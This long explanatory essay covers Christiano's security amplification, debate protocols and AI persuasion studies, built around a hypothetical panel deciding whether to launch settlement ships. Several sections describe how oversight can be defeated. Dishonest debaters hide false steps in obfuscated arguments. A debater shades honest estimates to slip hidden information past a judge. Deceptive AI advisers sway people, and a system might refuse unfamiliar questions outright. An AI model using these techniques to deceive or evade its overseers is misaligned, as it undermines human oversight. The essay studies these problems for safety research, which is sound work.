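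Suppose that *k*<sub>A</sub> is 30, *k*<sub>0</sub> is 20, and every division produces pieces that are at least 2 units simpler than the whole. An input of complexity 31 could be an attack on Anna if she read it herself. The group divides it into pieces of complexity 29 or less, which are all safe for the people who read them, so the simplest attack on the group has a complexity of at least 32. The simplest attack on a group made up of such groups has a complexity of at least 34, and each further level adds at least 2. If *k*<sub>A</sub> were 15, however, the argument would fail, because some of the questions that nobody could divide might be attacks.

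This reasoning depends on a procedure for dividing questions and a suitable measure of their complexity. It also depends on guarantees that the pieces are always simpler than the original question, that the simplest questions are safe, and that a group of cooperative people will itself be cooperative. Christiano proposed meta-execution as the procedure for dividing questions.

To define the measure, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random, by any method that is not actively malicious. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or sort all possible questions into a hierarchy and flip coins to move down it. Half of the time, he picks a question in this way and then takes a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. The chance that the whole procedure produces a question *Q* is µ(*Q*), and the complexity of *Q* is

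*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

A question is complex if Christiano would be very unlikely to think of it by chance. With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, so a question with a chance of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Guessing ten coin flips correctly is equally unlikely. Each extra bit doubles the number of random questions a searcher should expect to draw before finding that one. If every round of amplification adds a fixed number of bits to the simplest attack, the attacker's search grows by a fixed factor each time, as security amplification requires. If the 2-unit steps in the example are measured in bits, each round makes the attack four times harder to find.

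A long input can be less complex, in this sense, than a short one. A request for the capital of France and its population is longer than a particular string of 12 random letters, but people are far more likely to think of it. Christiano also extends the measure to attackers who generate inputs by their own random process. An attacker's complexity depends on how many ordinary random questions someone would have to sift through to find one that could have come from the attacker.

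### How much simpler are the pieces?

The argument needs each subquestion *Q*′ to be simpler than the question it came from, which means that the random procedure must be more likely to produce it. Suppose that *Q*′ could come up in answering several parent questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, and that each parent has *N* subquestions. The procedure looks for a subquestion half of the time. When it does, it picks the parent *Q*ᵢ with probability µ(*Q*ᵢ) and then picks *Q*′ from that parent's subquestions with probability 1/*N*. Multiplying these probabilities and adding up the results for all the parents gives a lower limit on µ(*Q*′), because the procedure can also arrive at *Q*′ in other ways:

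µ(*Q*′) > Σ µ(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*.

With 16 subquestions per parent, 2*N* is 32. If all the parents are equally likely, the bound gives these results:

| Number of possible parents | µ(*Q*′) is more than | Guaranteed fall in complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 × µ(*Q*) | none |
| 40 | 1.25 × µ(*Q*) | about 0.3 bits |
| 320 | 10 × µ(*Q*) | about 3.3 bits |

The guarantee begins at 32 possible parent questions, so each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent (log₂ 32 = 5). If a helper who reads the subquestion could guess the parent with a probability above 1 in 32, the bound no longer ensures that dividing the question has made it simpler.

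In Christiano's example, someone might ask when an event happened to work out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. A helper who is asked for the date can't tell which. Anna's subquestions reveal much more. Anyone who reads "Could people on Earth restrain a settlement after launch?" will guess that somebody is deciding whether to launch one. By this measure, her division of the panel's question guarantees very little protection. To get more, she would have to ask questions that revealed less about their purpose, and her helpers would then know less about what they were helping to decide.

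The bound is a minimum, and Christiano gives two reasons why complexity may fall further. Questions usually come from a range of possibilities, and the more varied they are, the more parents a subquestion effectively has. The random procedure may also be quite likely to produce a simple subquestion by some other method, even if that subquestion has few parents.

Christiano wrote that there was no way this definition could be the right one, though he thought a better one was possible. The argument is therefore an outline of a proof that still lacks its central definition. He thought an important ingredient of a better definition would be a way of dividing questions so that any small collection of subquestions could have come from a much larger collection of parent questions. Mathematicians call a network with this property a small-set expander.

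### Are the simplest questions safe?

Even if division always works, the questions at the bottom of the tree must be harmless to the people who answer them. Christiano proposed testing this by having people search for attacks. The test subject would be a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had heard about every known danger. A searcher who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten searchers produce 2 million. Christiano thought that, with some effort, searchers could find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If they found them 50 times as often, a year's work by ten searchers would be equivalent to testing 100 million random questions.

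Christiano said he would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and suspected that if it did, training could strengthen the overseer against it. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but did not know where between them attacks would begin to appear. These figures are guesses, and nobody could check most of the range between them. Searchers could test 10⁸ questions, but testing 10³⁰ without shortcuts would take 5 × 10²⁴ person-years.

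If a search of 100 million random questions found no attacks, the searchers could be 95 percent confident that attacks made up less than about 3 in 100 million of the questions the procedure produces. That might be enough for a tree of 88,573 sessions, but the complexity argument may need much larger trees. If every division achieved only the fall of 3.3 bits (a factor of ten) that the bound guarantees with 320 parents, getting from 10³⁰ down to 10⁸ would take 22 levels. With 16 subquestions at each level, the bottom level alone would contain about 3 × 10²⁶ questions. With 40 parents, it would take 227 levels. Real divisions might do much better than the guaranteed minimum, but no panel could hire enough people for a tree anywhere near this size, so the panel would have to rely on distilled models.

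The test also assumes that the searchers can recognize an attack. That is a fair assumption if the attack makes the overseer lie or sabotage the work. Value corruption is harder to detect because a participant can stay cooperative while their values change. To detect it, the searchers would need to measure people's values before and after each question and decide which changes those people would reject if they understood them.

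### From random questions to permitted inputs

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders applied Christiano's two figures to the low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only inputs from a fixed set. Saunders assumed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set could hold every two-word phrase, and the larger could hold every phrase of about seven words, of which there are 10²⁸. In ordinary English, where each word makes the next easier to predict, the same range of set sizes corresponds to 10 to 38 words. For images in 16 shades of grey, it corresponds to 6 to 24 pixels.

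Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in 38 words, the upper end of the range, in about nine seconds, and 15,000 words in an hour. A one-hour session with unrestricted reading would therefore let in about 400 times as much text as an amount Christiano already considered unsafe.

However, the conversion changes what the figures mean. Christiano was estimating how many questions someone could draw at random before finding an attack, whereas Saunders treats the same figures as the number of different inputs an overseer is allowed to see. The two would roughly coincide if every permitted input were equally likely to be drawn, but the random procedure would produce some common questions repeatedly and almost never produce most of the permitted two-word phrases, such as "marzipan tribunal". A hundred million draws could therefore reveal no attack while leaving many of the permitted phrases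 untested. Even if all 10⁸ inputs were equally likely, 10⁸ random draws would miss about 37 percent of them. To be sure that a fixed set is safe, the searchers would have to check every input in it.

Since probabilities cannot add up to more than one, at most 10⁸ questions can each have a chance of at least 1 in 10⁸. The questions below any given level of complexity therefore form a finite set, and Christiano described an overseer who could respond only to the billion most common questions. But such a set contains the questions people are most likely to ask, whatever their length, so it differs from the set of all two-word phrases. Saunders's conversion gives a useful sense of scale, but the panel could not conclude from it that a particular seven-word question was dangerous or a particular two-word one safe.

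### Replacing the person with a table

A lookup table can replace a low-bandwidth overseer, even one who sometimes responds differently to the same input, because the organiser can record several responses and choose among them at random. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a vast number of calls to a lookup table could accomplish a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. At 30 seconds per entry, a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 400 person-years to fill.

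Dai asked what purpose the people would then serve. If they can't use what they know about language and other people, they are "human transistors" carrying out a mechanical procedure that researchers might as well program into a computer. Christiano gave two answers in the discussion below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. The first, which he considered more important, was that researchers might be able to write a program that worked but was too slow to be useful, and amplification with distillation could produce a fast approximation of it. The second was that even people who see very little at a time can express much more than hand-written rules can. Saunders gave the example of a helper who has to supply the meaning of a word. In a world without dictionaries, explaining the task to the helper would be much easier than writing a dictionary.

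On this view, most of the safety comes from preparation. Saunders pointed out that overseers can see and think very little while answering, but that nothing limits how much work goes into preparing them. Researchers could train them in AI safety, give them a manual on how to divide questions without causing harm, and spend a long time trying to trick them before letting them begin. Saunders argued that this preparation should be safe because people would do it under normal circumstances. For the panel, however, such preparation brings back the kind of deliberation that short sessions were meant to avoid. The people writing the manual may work for years, read whatever they like, and discuss it at length with one another. If someone corrupts their values during that time, the corruption could reach every session that follows the manual.

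High-bandwidth sessions, in which people read freely, rely less on preparation. Someone can summarise the considerations for a wise participant, who then uses common sense and judgment that nobody has had to write down. Saunders thought some version of this could be tried straight away, whereas a low-bandwidth design would first need an explicit account of how to make progress in philosophy. Christiano left open an alternative to restricting inputs, in which the overseers stay vulnerable and training removes the weaknesses that the distilled model learned from them. That might protect an AI system, but it would not protect the people in the sessions.

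### Cooperative members, uncooperative group

The last of Christiano's five requirements concerns the group as a whole, which may do something none of its members would have wanted even if no attack reaches any of them. In Christiano's example, one helper answers "What does the user want?" and passes a description of the user's values to a second, who answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description will contain mistakes, and the second helper looks for whatever scores highest on it, mistakes included, so the result can be harmful even though both questions look harmless. If one of Anna's helpers reports that people want humanity to survive as long as possible, another might honestly answer that the ships should leave tomorrow, with passengers aboard whether they agree or not.

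Zhu gives a more ordinary example in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. One team that wants to raise YouTube's revenue sets a subgoal of increasing views, and a second team, which does not know why anyone wants more views, achieves it by counting each view three times. Christiano advises phrasing such questions so that they include the purpose and the uncertainty. The second helper should be asked what to do given a best guess about the user's values, so that it can reply that someone should check with the user first. This is in tension with the complexity bound, because a subquestion that includes its purpose makes its parent question easier to guess.

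Christiano saw another danger in ideas and habits that spread through a large group because they are good at spreading. An idea that people tend to repeat in their answers could become more common at every level of the tree, even if no outsider planted it. He thought reliability and security amplification, applied to groups as well as individuals, could probably deal with this, but he found the problem confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing. Zhu's FAQ lists as an open question how to make a group more capable without losing its members' good intentions.

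None of these guarantees would settle what happens to people's values. In his exchange with Dai below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano hoped to find a small set of basic reasoning steps that would remain cooperative however far anyone amplified it. He granted that even with such a set, the question of whether people could avoid value drift while deliberating would remain unsolved.

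## Which attacks would divided reasoning stop, and which would get through?

Christiano considered how his proposal would handle three hypothetical weaknesses: a phrase that disables anyone who reads it, an argument that convinces people when it should not, and a faulty intuition that nobody can break into steps. In each case he asked whether a round of division makes the attacker's work much harder. A weakness that stayed just as easy to exploit would limit how far security amplification could go. He found reasons for hope in all three cases, but no proof.

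### A phrase that disables the reader

Suppose that anyone who reads the words "not playing solitaire" stops cooperating. In a harder version, thinking of the phrase is enough, so a helper who has read "not playing so" may guess the ending and fail at once. Christiano rules out finding the phrase and banning it. The defence has to work for groups too weak to find the phrase, and against attackers cleverer than they are.

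If a stranger hides the phrase in a letter to the panel, meta-execution splits the phrase up before anyone reads it. One helper sees "playing", another sees "solitaire", and the person who assembles the sentence sees something like "the assertion that [x] does not have property [y]". The group may be able to work out what the sentence means even though nobody has seen all of it. Reading a long letter word by word is less slow than it sounds, because each round of amplification does only part of the splitting. One round can divide the letter into sentences, and the next can divide the sentences into words.

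The attacker now has to get a helper to write the phrase. The letter might describe a man with a pack of cards in such detail that any natural summary would mention the game he isn't playing. Helpers can resist by varying their wording at random. If a helper chooses among 20 equally good summaries and one contains the phrase, the attack works one time in 20. That is too often for a large tree, so the defence works only if helpers would almost never write the phrase. Reliability amplification could then outvote the rare accidents. If the dangerous phrase were as common as "one more", Christiano thought that nothing could be done, because a person with that weakness would not be secure enough to start with.

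### An argument more convincing than it should be

Christiano expects people's beliefs to become more accurate when they hear other people's arguments. He worries more about arguments from more powerful minds, because they might persuade people of almost anything. Splitting up the words of such an argument does not protect against this, since somebody eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound.

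The group therefore has to divide the judging as well. Anna asks whether [conclusion] follows from [premise 1] and [premise 2] without opening any of the three, and her helpers assess the argument using rules they trust more than their first reactions. Christiano counts a judgment as mistaken if the person who made it would think, once they fully understood how they reached it, that they should not have been persuaded. This is close to the definition of value corruption, and it suggests a test in which Anna reads a record of the steps the group took to assess the letter and asks whether those steps should have convinced anyone.

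If the record convinces Anna and the conclusion is still wrong, one of the steps may contain a persuasive trick, which further division might expose. Alternatively, the record as a whole may mislead her, and that failure could repeat at every level of review. An attacker might find an argument that convinces Anna, makes her assessment look sound when she reviews it, and makes that review look sound when someone reviews it in turn. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If one exists, attacking the group is no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds the group completes.

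He was unsure whether such an argument should count as an attack. He conceded that a plainly wrong argument might be of this kind, but found it very hard to construct a plausible example. An argument that survives every level of review seemed to him "convincing for endorsed reasons".

Divided reasoning should resist a closed doctrine better than one scholar's long study would. A creed which teaches that doubt is a symptom of corruption gives believers a reason to dismiss every objection, including objections to that teaching. But fresh helpers do not start out as believers, so the creed would succeed only if they accepted the teaching in isolation, where it looks weak. Division offers no protection against an error that all the helpers already share. In Aristotle's Athens, most helpers would probably have agreed that some people are natural slaves, and they would have endorsed one another's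 reasons at every level.

Christiano thought the method was much more likely to fail earlier, because people would find they could not assess arguments abstractly and had to read them directly. He proposed testing this with human participants. They could judge the same arguments both ways, or a group could try to make decisions without any member encountering a chosen idea while an adversary tried to slip it in.

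### An intuition that nobody can take apart

Christiano imagines questions that a person can understand within 20 seconds and answer by intuition, with no visible steps and no way to explain the answer. Most of these answers may be right, but a few may be badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker would build an argument that depends on one of the wrong answers.

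Suppose the stranger's letter asks readers to picture a child who will never be born if the ships wait, and every helper who does so feels that waiting would be monstrous. The group can't divide that feeling into parts, but it can examine it from outside. Anna can ask helpers the same question with details changed, such as a delay of ten years instead of a thousand. She can give others an abstract description of the case and ask them to look for reasons to distrust people's reactions to it, and to compare those reactions with reactions to similar cases. She can also treat the helpers' strong feeling as evidence without having to share it.

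These checks should catch an intuition that depends on the wording or on an irrelevant detail, but not one that is wrong about a whole subject. For example, someone whose instincts about killing are based on death being permanent may make the same mistake in every version of a case about creatures that a computer can restore from a file. Christiano again questioned whether a reaction that survives all the checks should count as a vulnerability. If Dai is right that people judge sensibly only within a small range of situations, such a reaction should sometimes count as one.

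Christiano later noted that meta-execution cannot work on its own. This applies to all three cases, so his arguments are best read as describing what a better method of division would have to achieve.

### When every part is sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, argued that a group could go wrong even if nobody in it did. He asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like in practice, and Christiano described people who live for a single day and route messages by one another's phone numbers, without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of an English speaker who answers letters in Chinese by following rules for shuffling slips of paper.

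In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky applies the Chinese room story to goodness. The room can understand Chinese even if the man inside does not, and similarly, the room need not share the man's good character. If good people operate the parts of a computer by hand and nobody understands the program, their morality has no effect on what the program does. Letting them break the rules when they see fit would not help, because they can't tell which departures would do good.

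Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but replied that harm results from "specific optimization pressures", meaning processes that search for whatever scores highest on some measure. He planned to start with people who are not doing any harmful search, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a group can become much more capable in this way. Yudkowsky also doubted that people who work for one day could together master advanced mathematics, but his worry about goodness applies even if they can. For example, a group that searched for outputs its members approved of would probably learn to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that such manipulation would defeat the purpose. He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed and running experiments.

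A harmful search can easily start from the pair of questions "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, one participant suggested that the second question might be acceptable if the first helper's description of the values were good enough or the search gentle enough. Christiano replied that it is a bad question regardless. The second helper needs to know that the description is uncertain and also whose values it is meant to describe. Without knowing whose values they are, the helper can't tell what information would improve the description. If the helper's plan comes to include stopping the user from interfering, the helper should notice that this step is bad.

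To avoid such questions, Anna has to know which ones start a harmful search, and that takes more than good sense. Christiano expected people to manage this mainly because he expected progress on the theory. He was not certain they could keep up the precaution through a whole tree, and he thought doing so would probably make the tree larger.

### Arguments that hide their flaws

A group can also fail because the mistakes in a long argument are too hard to find. Researchers found this problem while studying debate, a method related to amplification that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, breaking large claims into smaller ones and narrowing their disagreement until a human has to judge only one small point. The judge is in effect working in a short session and seeing only part of the argument.

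Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop several tricks, including evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they could not stop obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long chain of reasoning with a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can only insist that there is probably a mistake somewhere.

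The dishonest debater builds such an argument from many supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if their answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that each claim is true and supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater can therefore expect several of the claims to be false without knowing which.

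Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be very hard to factor. A quick test can show that the number has smaller factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which claim is false could also factor the number.

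Now suppose the stranger's letter contains 1,000 steps, one of which is false. If the panel assigns each of 50 helpers one random step to check, there is a 5 percent chance that any of them will see the mistake. Otherwise, every helper will honestly report that their step is fine. No one has corrupted them, and checking the same steps more carefully would reveal nothing.

Rejecting all long arguments would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Two of the honest arguments in the physics debates had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a point to decide correctly. If an argument has a hundred independent steps, each 99 percent certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 percent.

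Barnes and Christiano concluded that obfuscation may limit both debate and amplification. People can trust a divided argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws do not matter. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover picks one, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. A human judges the final subclaim. The prover gains points for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors.

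If the prover hides one false subclaim among ten and neither side knows where it is, the estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by 10 percentage points, and can exploit only that error. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator using computing effort comparable to the prover's can, on average, produce probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth.

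An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the correct answers to the subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 100 steps being right, ρ is 100, and in the worst case a 1 percent chance of error in each step makes the conclusion certain to be false. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument.

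The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average across many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each division, so the factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 280 trillion for 16. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the original main theorem. Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it solved the examples from the human debates, and added that the honest debaters there might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

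*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules and a guarantee for each individual question. One debater divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or can pick a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each one matters, and examine it further. Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim is enough to make the conclusion false, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

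The required effort grows by a factor of ρ at each level. With ten levels and a ρ of 4, the debaters would have to repeat the procedure about a million times to have a good chance of catching a lie. A full tree with 99 subclaims at each division would have about 90 billion billion claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that debaters can consult but not look inside. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, replaces the two debaters with a single prover. One version requires the result to hold even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Li and colleagues identify this requirement as a special case of their condition.

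Anna's tree does badly by this standard. If her advice to wait depends on all three helpers' answers being right, ρ is 3. If every other division is like hers, ten levels give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, the number of sessions on the bottom level. Random checking would then be no less work than checking them all. It would help only if her arguments had several independent considerations supporting the same conclusion.

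The evidence from trained models is thin. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on reading comprehension questions. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover hardly changed its behavior. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how the models learn. But the models were small and often wrote subclaims unrelated to the main claim, and the experiment did not test hidden flaws. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had better results with stronger models. Debate helped weaker AI judges more than consultancy, in which a single AI adviser makes a case, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Restricting what human judges can see might push them below a similar threshold.

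### When the people at the bottom are wrong

The proofs about debate assume that the human's answers are correct. If someone has corrupted the person judging at the bottom of the debate tree, or the question is one that people don't judge sensibly, even a perfectly played debate gives the wrong result. Irving discusses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute.

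He assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The debater trying to refute a claim may choose up to that fraction of questions and replace the human answers with any others. The claim wins only if some argument for it still succeeds after these replacements. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the post leaves open how much of the result would hold for realistic debaters.

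The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 99 percent of the questions they normally meet, while a debate steers them almost entirely to the other 1 percent. A commenter raised the opposite problem with an example about computer programs. Applied to settlement ships, the problem is that a refuting debater who may overwrite the answers to 1 percent of all questions could easily overwrite every answer about the ships, and no argument about them could survive.

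The same commenter asked how to measure ε for questions nobody has the right answers to. The reply was that bigger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. To use this method on short sessions, the panel would have to judge them against the long deliberation it was trying to avoid. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, which would set ε by usefulness rather than safety.

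Dai also argued to Irving that debates could confront people with kinds of questions they had never considered, which they can handle only through slow philosophical thought. Irving hoped that a system could at least recognise the limits of human theories and decline to answer questions beyond them. He pointed out that physicists knew where they had tested Newton's theory before they had a better one. Dai doubted that anyone could identify such limits in philosophy. Even if someone could, a system that declined unfamiliar questions might refuse the panel's question at the outset.

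### True statements chosen for their effect

A debate can reach the right answer and still influence people in ways they did not agree to. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater often has many honest ways to win, and can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They model a debater who also wants to convey information about something outside the judge's question. The debater shades each numerical estimate too slightly to lose the debate. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for consistent bias across several rounds, which limits this but does not rule it out.

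The model measures how much information reaches the judge, not whether the judge's beliefs or values change. The influence it describes is still closer to value corruption than an obfuscated argument is, because it does not depend on a false conclusion. Short sessions could help, since a participant who sees only two or three rounds would receive little of the accumulated bias. But the bias could still build up in Anna's final answer, which draws on all the rounds.

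## Are people harder to sway in short sessions?

A bias that builds up over many rounds is a reason to keep each person's exposure brief. But some influences may work quickly. A skilled persuader might win someone over in ten minutes, and a hurried reader might accept an argument whose flaws they would notice with more patience. Short sessions make corruption less likely only if the danger grows with time, so the panel needs to know how a person's risk changes from hour to hour.

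### Constant, rising and falling risk

Suppose the settlement question needs 100 hours of work, and the panel can give all of it to one scholar or one hour each to 100 helpers. Assume corruption is permanent and the helpers' risks are independent. The risks here are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on the pattern of risk.

If the risk of corruption is 0.1 percent in every hour, the scholar has a 9.5 percent chance of being corrupted over 100 hours (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>). The chance that at least one of the 100 helpers is corrupted is the same. Dividing the work only limits the damage, because a corrupted helper has done one hour of the work, while a corrupted scholar may write the whole conclusion.

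Risk might instead rise as people tire or grow attached to a theory. If the risk is 0.1 percent in the first hour, 0.2 percent in the second and so on, the scholar faces a 10 percent risk in the last hour and a total risk of over 99 percent. No helper works longer than an hour, so the group's total risk stays at 9.5 percent.

The hourly risk of being swayed might also fall during a long session, because people have time to catch their mistakes. If the risk is 1 percent in the first hour, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on, a scholar who works for 100 hours has a total risk of about 5 percent. If 100 helpers work for one hour each instead, every helper faces the full 1 percent, and the chance that at least one is swayed is 63 percent.

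| Risk in hour *t* | Scholar corrupted | At least one helper corrupted | Scholar's work affected, on average | Helpers' work affected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% × *t* | over 99% | 9.5% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 1% / *t* | 5% | 63% | 4% | 1% |

The last two columns count the hours someone works during or after their corruption. Even when risk falls with time, the helpers do less corrupted work in total than the scholar, so a panel that can outvote a few odd answers might still prefer the helpers. If a single bad answer can spoil the conclusion, the 63 percent matters more. Outvoting would not help if all 100 helpers read the same misleading letter.

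### How much can one conversation do?

Fifteen minutes is long enough to change many people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. People who talked to an AI system moved about 14 points further towards its position than people who chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people about 8 points. Of the participants who had opposed the proposal and then talked to an AI system, 48 percent ended up supporting it.

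*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a brief, open attempt at persuasion with a long, hidden one. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

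The covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the topic, so its eight weeks may have contained very little persuasion, whereas the few minutes of open conversation stayed on the subject throughout. The result suggests that calendar time gives the panel little indication of danger, and that the amount of argument a person attends to matters more.

On that measure, a short session could be riskier than an ordinary week. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. In everyday life, people can change the subject or close the window, but Anna's helper has agreed to spend an hour attending carefully to whatever the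 envelope contains, which is much closer to what participants do in a persuasion experiment.

### Does more exposure add much?

Much of the effect of persuasion seems to come in the first minute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared AI conversations averaging nine minutes with a static message of about 200 words. The conversations were 41 percent more persuasive with one model and 52 percent more with another. Most people can read 200 words in less than a minute, so the message achieved about two-thirds of the conversations' effect in roughly a tenth of the time.

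Other comparisons found even less benefit from conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interacting with an AI system was much more persuasive than reading one generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight sets of results from single messages with four from conversations and found no statistically significant difference. With only 12 sets, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of time, because a persuader in a conversation can also respond to objections.

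One experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to showing what the extra exposure adds. Their AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points to about 9.7, level with that of debaters who had trained against the AI. Simple division gives about 0.8 points for each of the first 12 claims and less than 0.2 for each of the next 25.

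The slowed system kept people talking for as many turns as before, so it was weaker because it presented less material. This favours limiting what a helper sees over limiting how long the helper thinks. Such limits would have to be strict, because a dozen claims, which fit easily on one page, retained about 70 percent of the effect. Participants also could not be relied on to filter out false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

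People become less likely to change sides as a conversation goes on. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that the share of participants who changed their position fell towards zero over the discussion, and that most people kept their position from the 21st turn. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants answered a series of questions while an AI system tried to steer them. Those with a deceptive adviser followed its advice less and less, while those with a truthful adviser followed it at a steady rate. People who had resisted the deceptive adviser once became much harder to mislead afterwards.

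These results resemble the falling-risk pattern, which is the worst one for short sessions. A helper who leaves after two questions has no chance to notice that the adviser is unreliable. But average risk can fall even if nobody learns anything. Suppose ten in every hundred people are easy to persuade and the rest are almost impossible to persuade. The ten change their minds early, and the later turns look safe because only the stubborn people are left.

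That explanation gives the panel much the same odds. A randomly chosen scholar has a 10 percent chance of being easy to persuade, but a group of 100 helpers will almost certainly include several such people. But the remedy would differ. If people learn to recognise deception, the panel should give them more time. If some people are more vulnerable than others, it should test candidates before hiring them.

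### How long the effects last

An early experiment suggested that a few minutes of conversation could have lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI system over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A follow-up with 1,297 people, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation and found that the effect persisted through most of the changes.

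Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports stray rows in the original study's public dataset and inconsistencies in how the researchers screened participants. Costello and his co-authors told *Science* that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, and the journal was evaluating that analysis when it published the notice.

In later experiments on political opinions, the effects of persuasion faded much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

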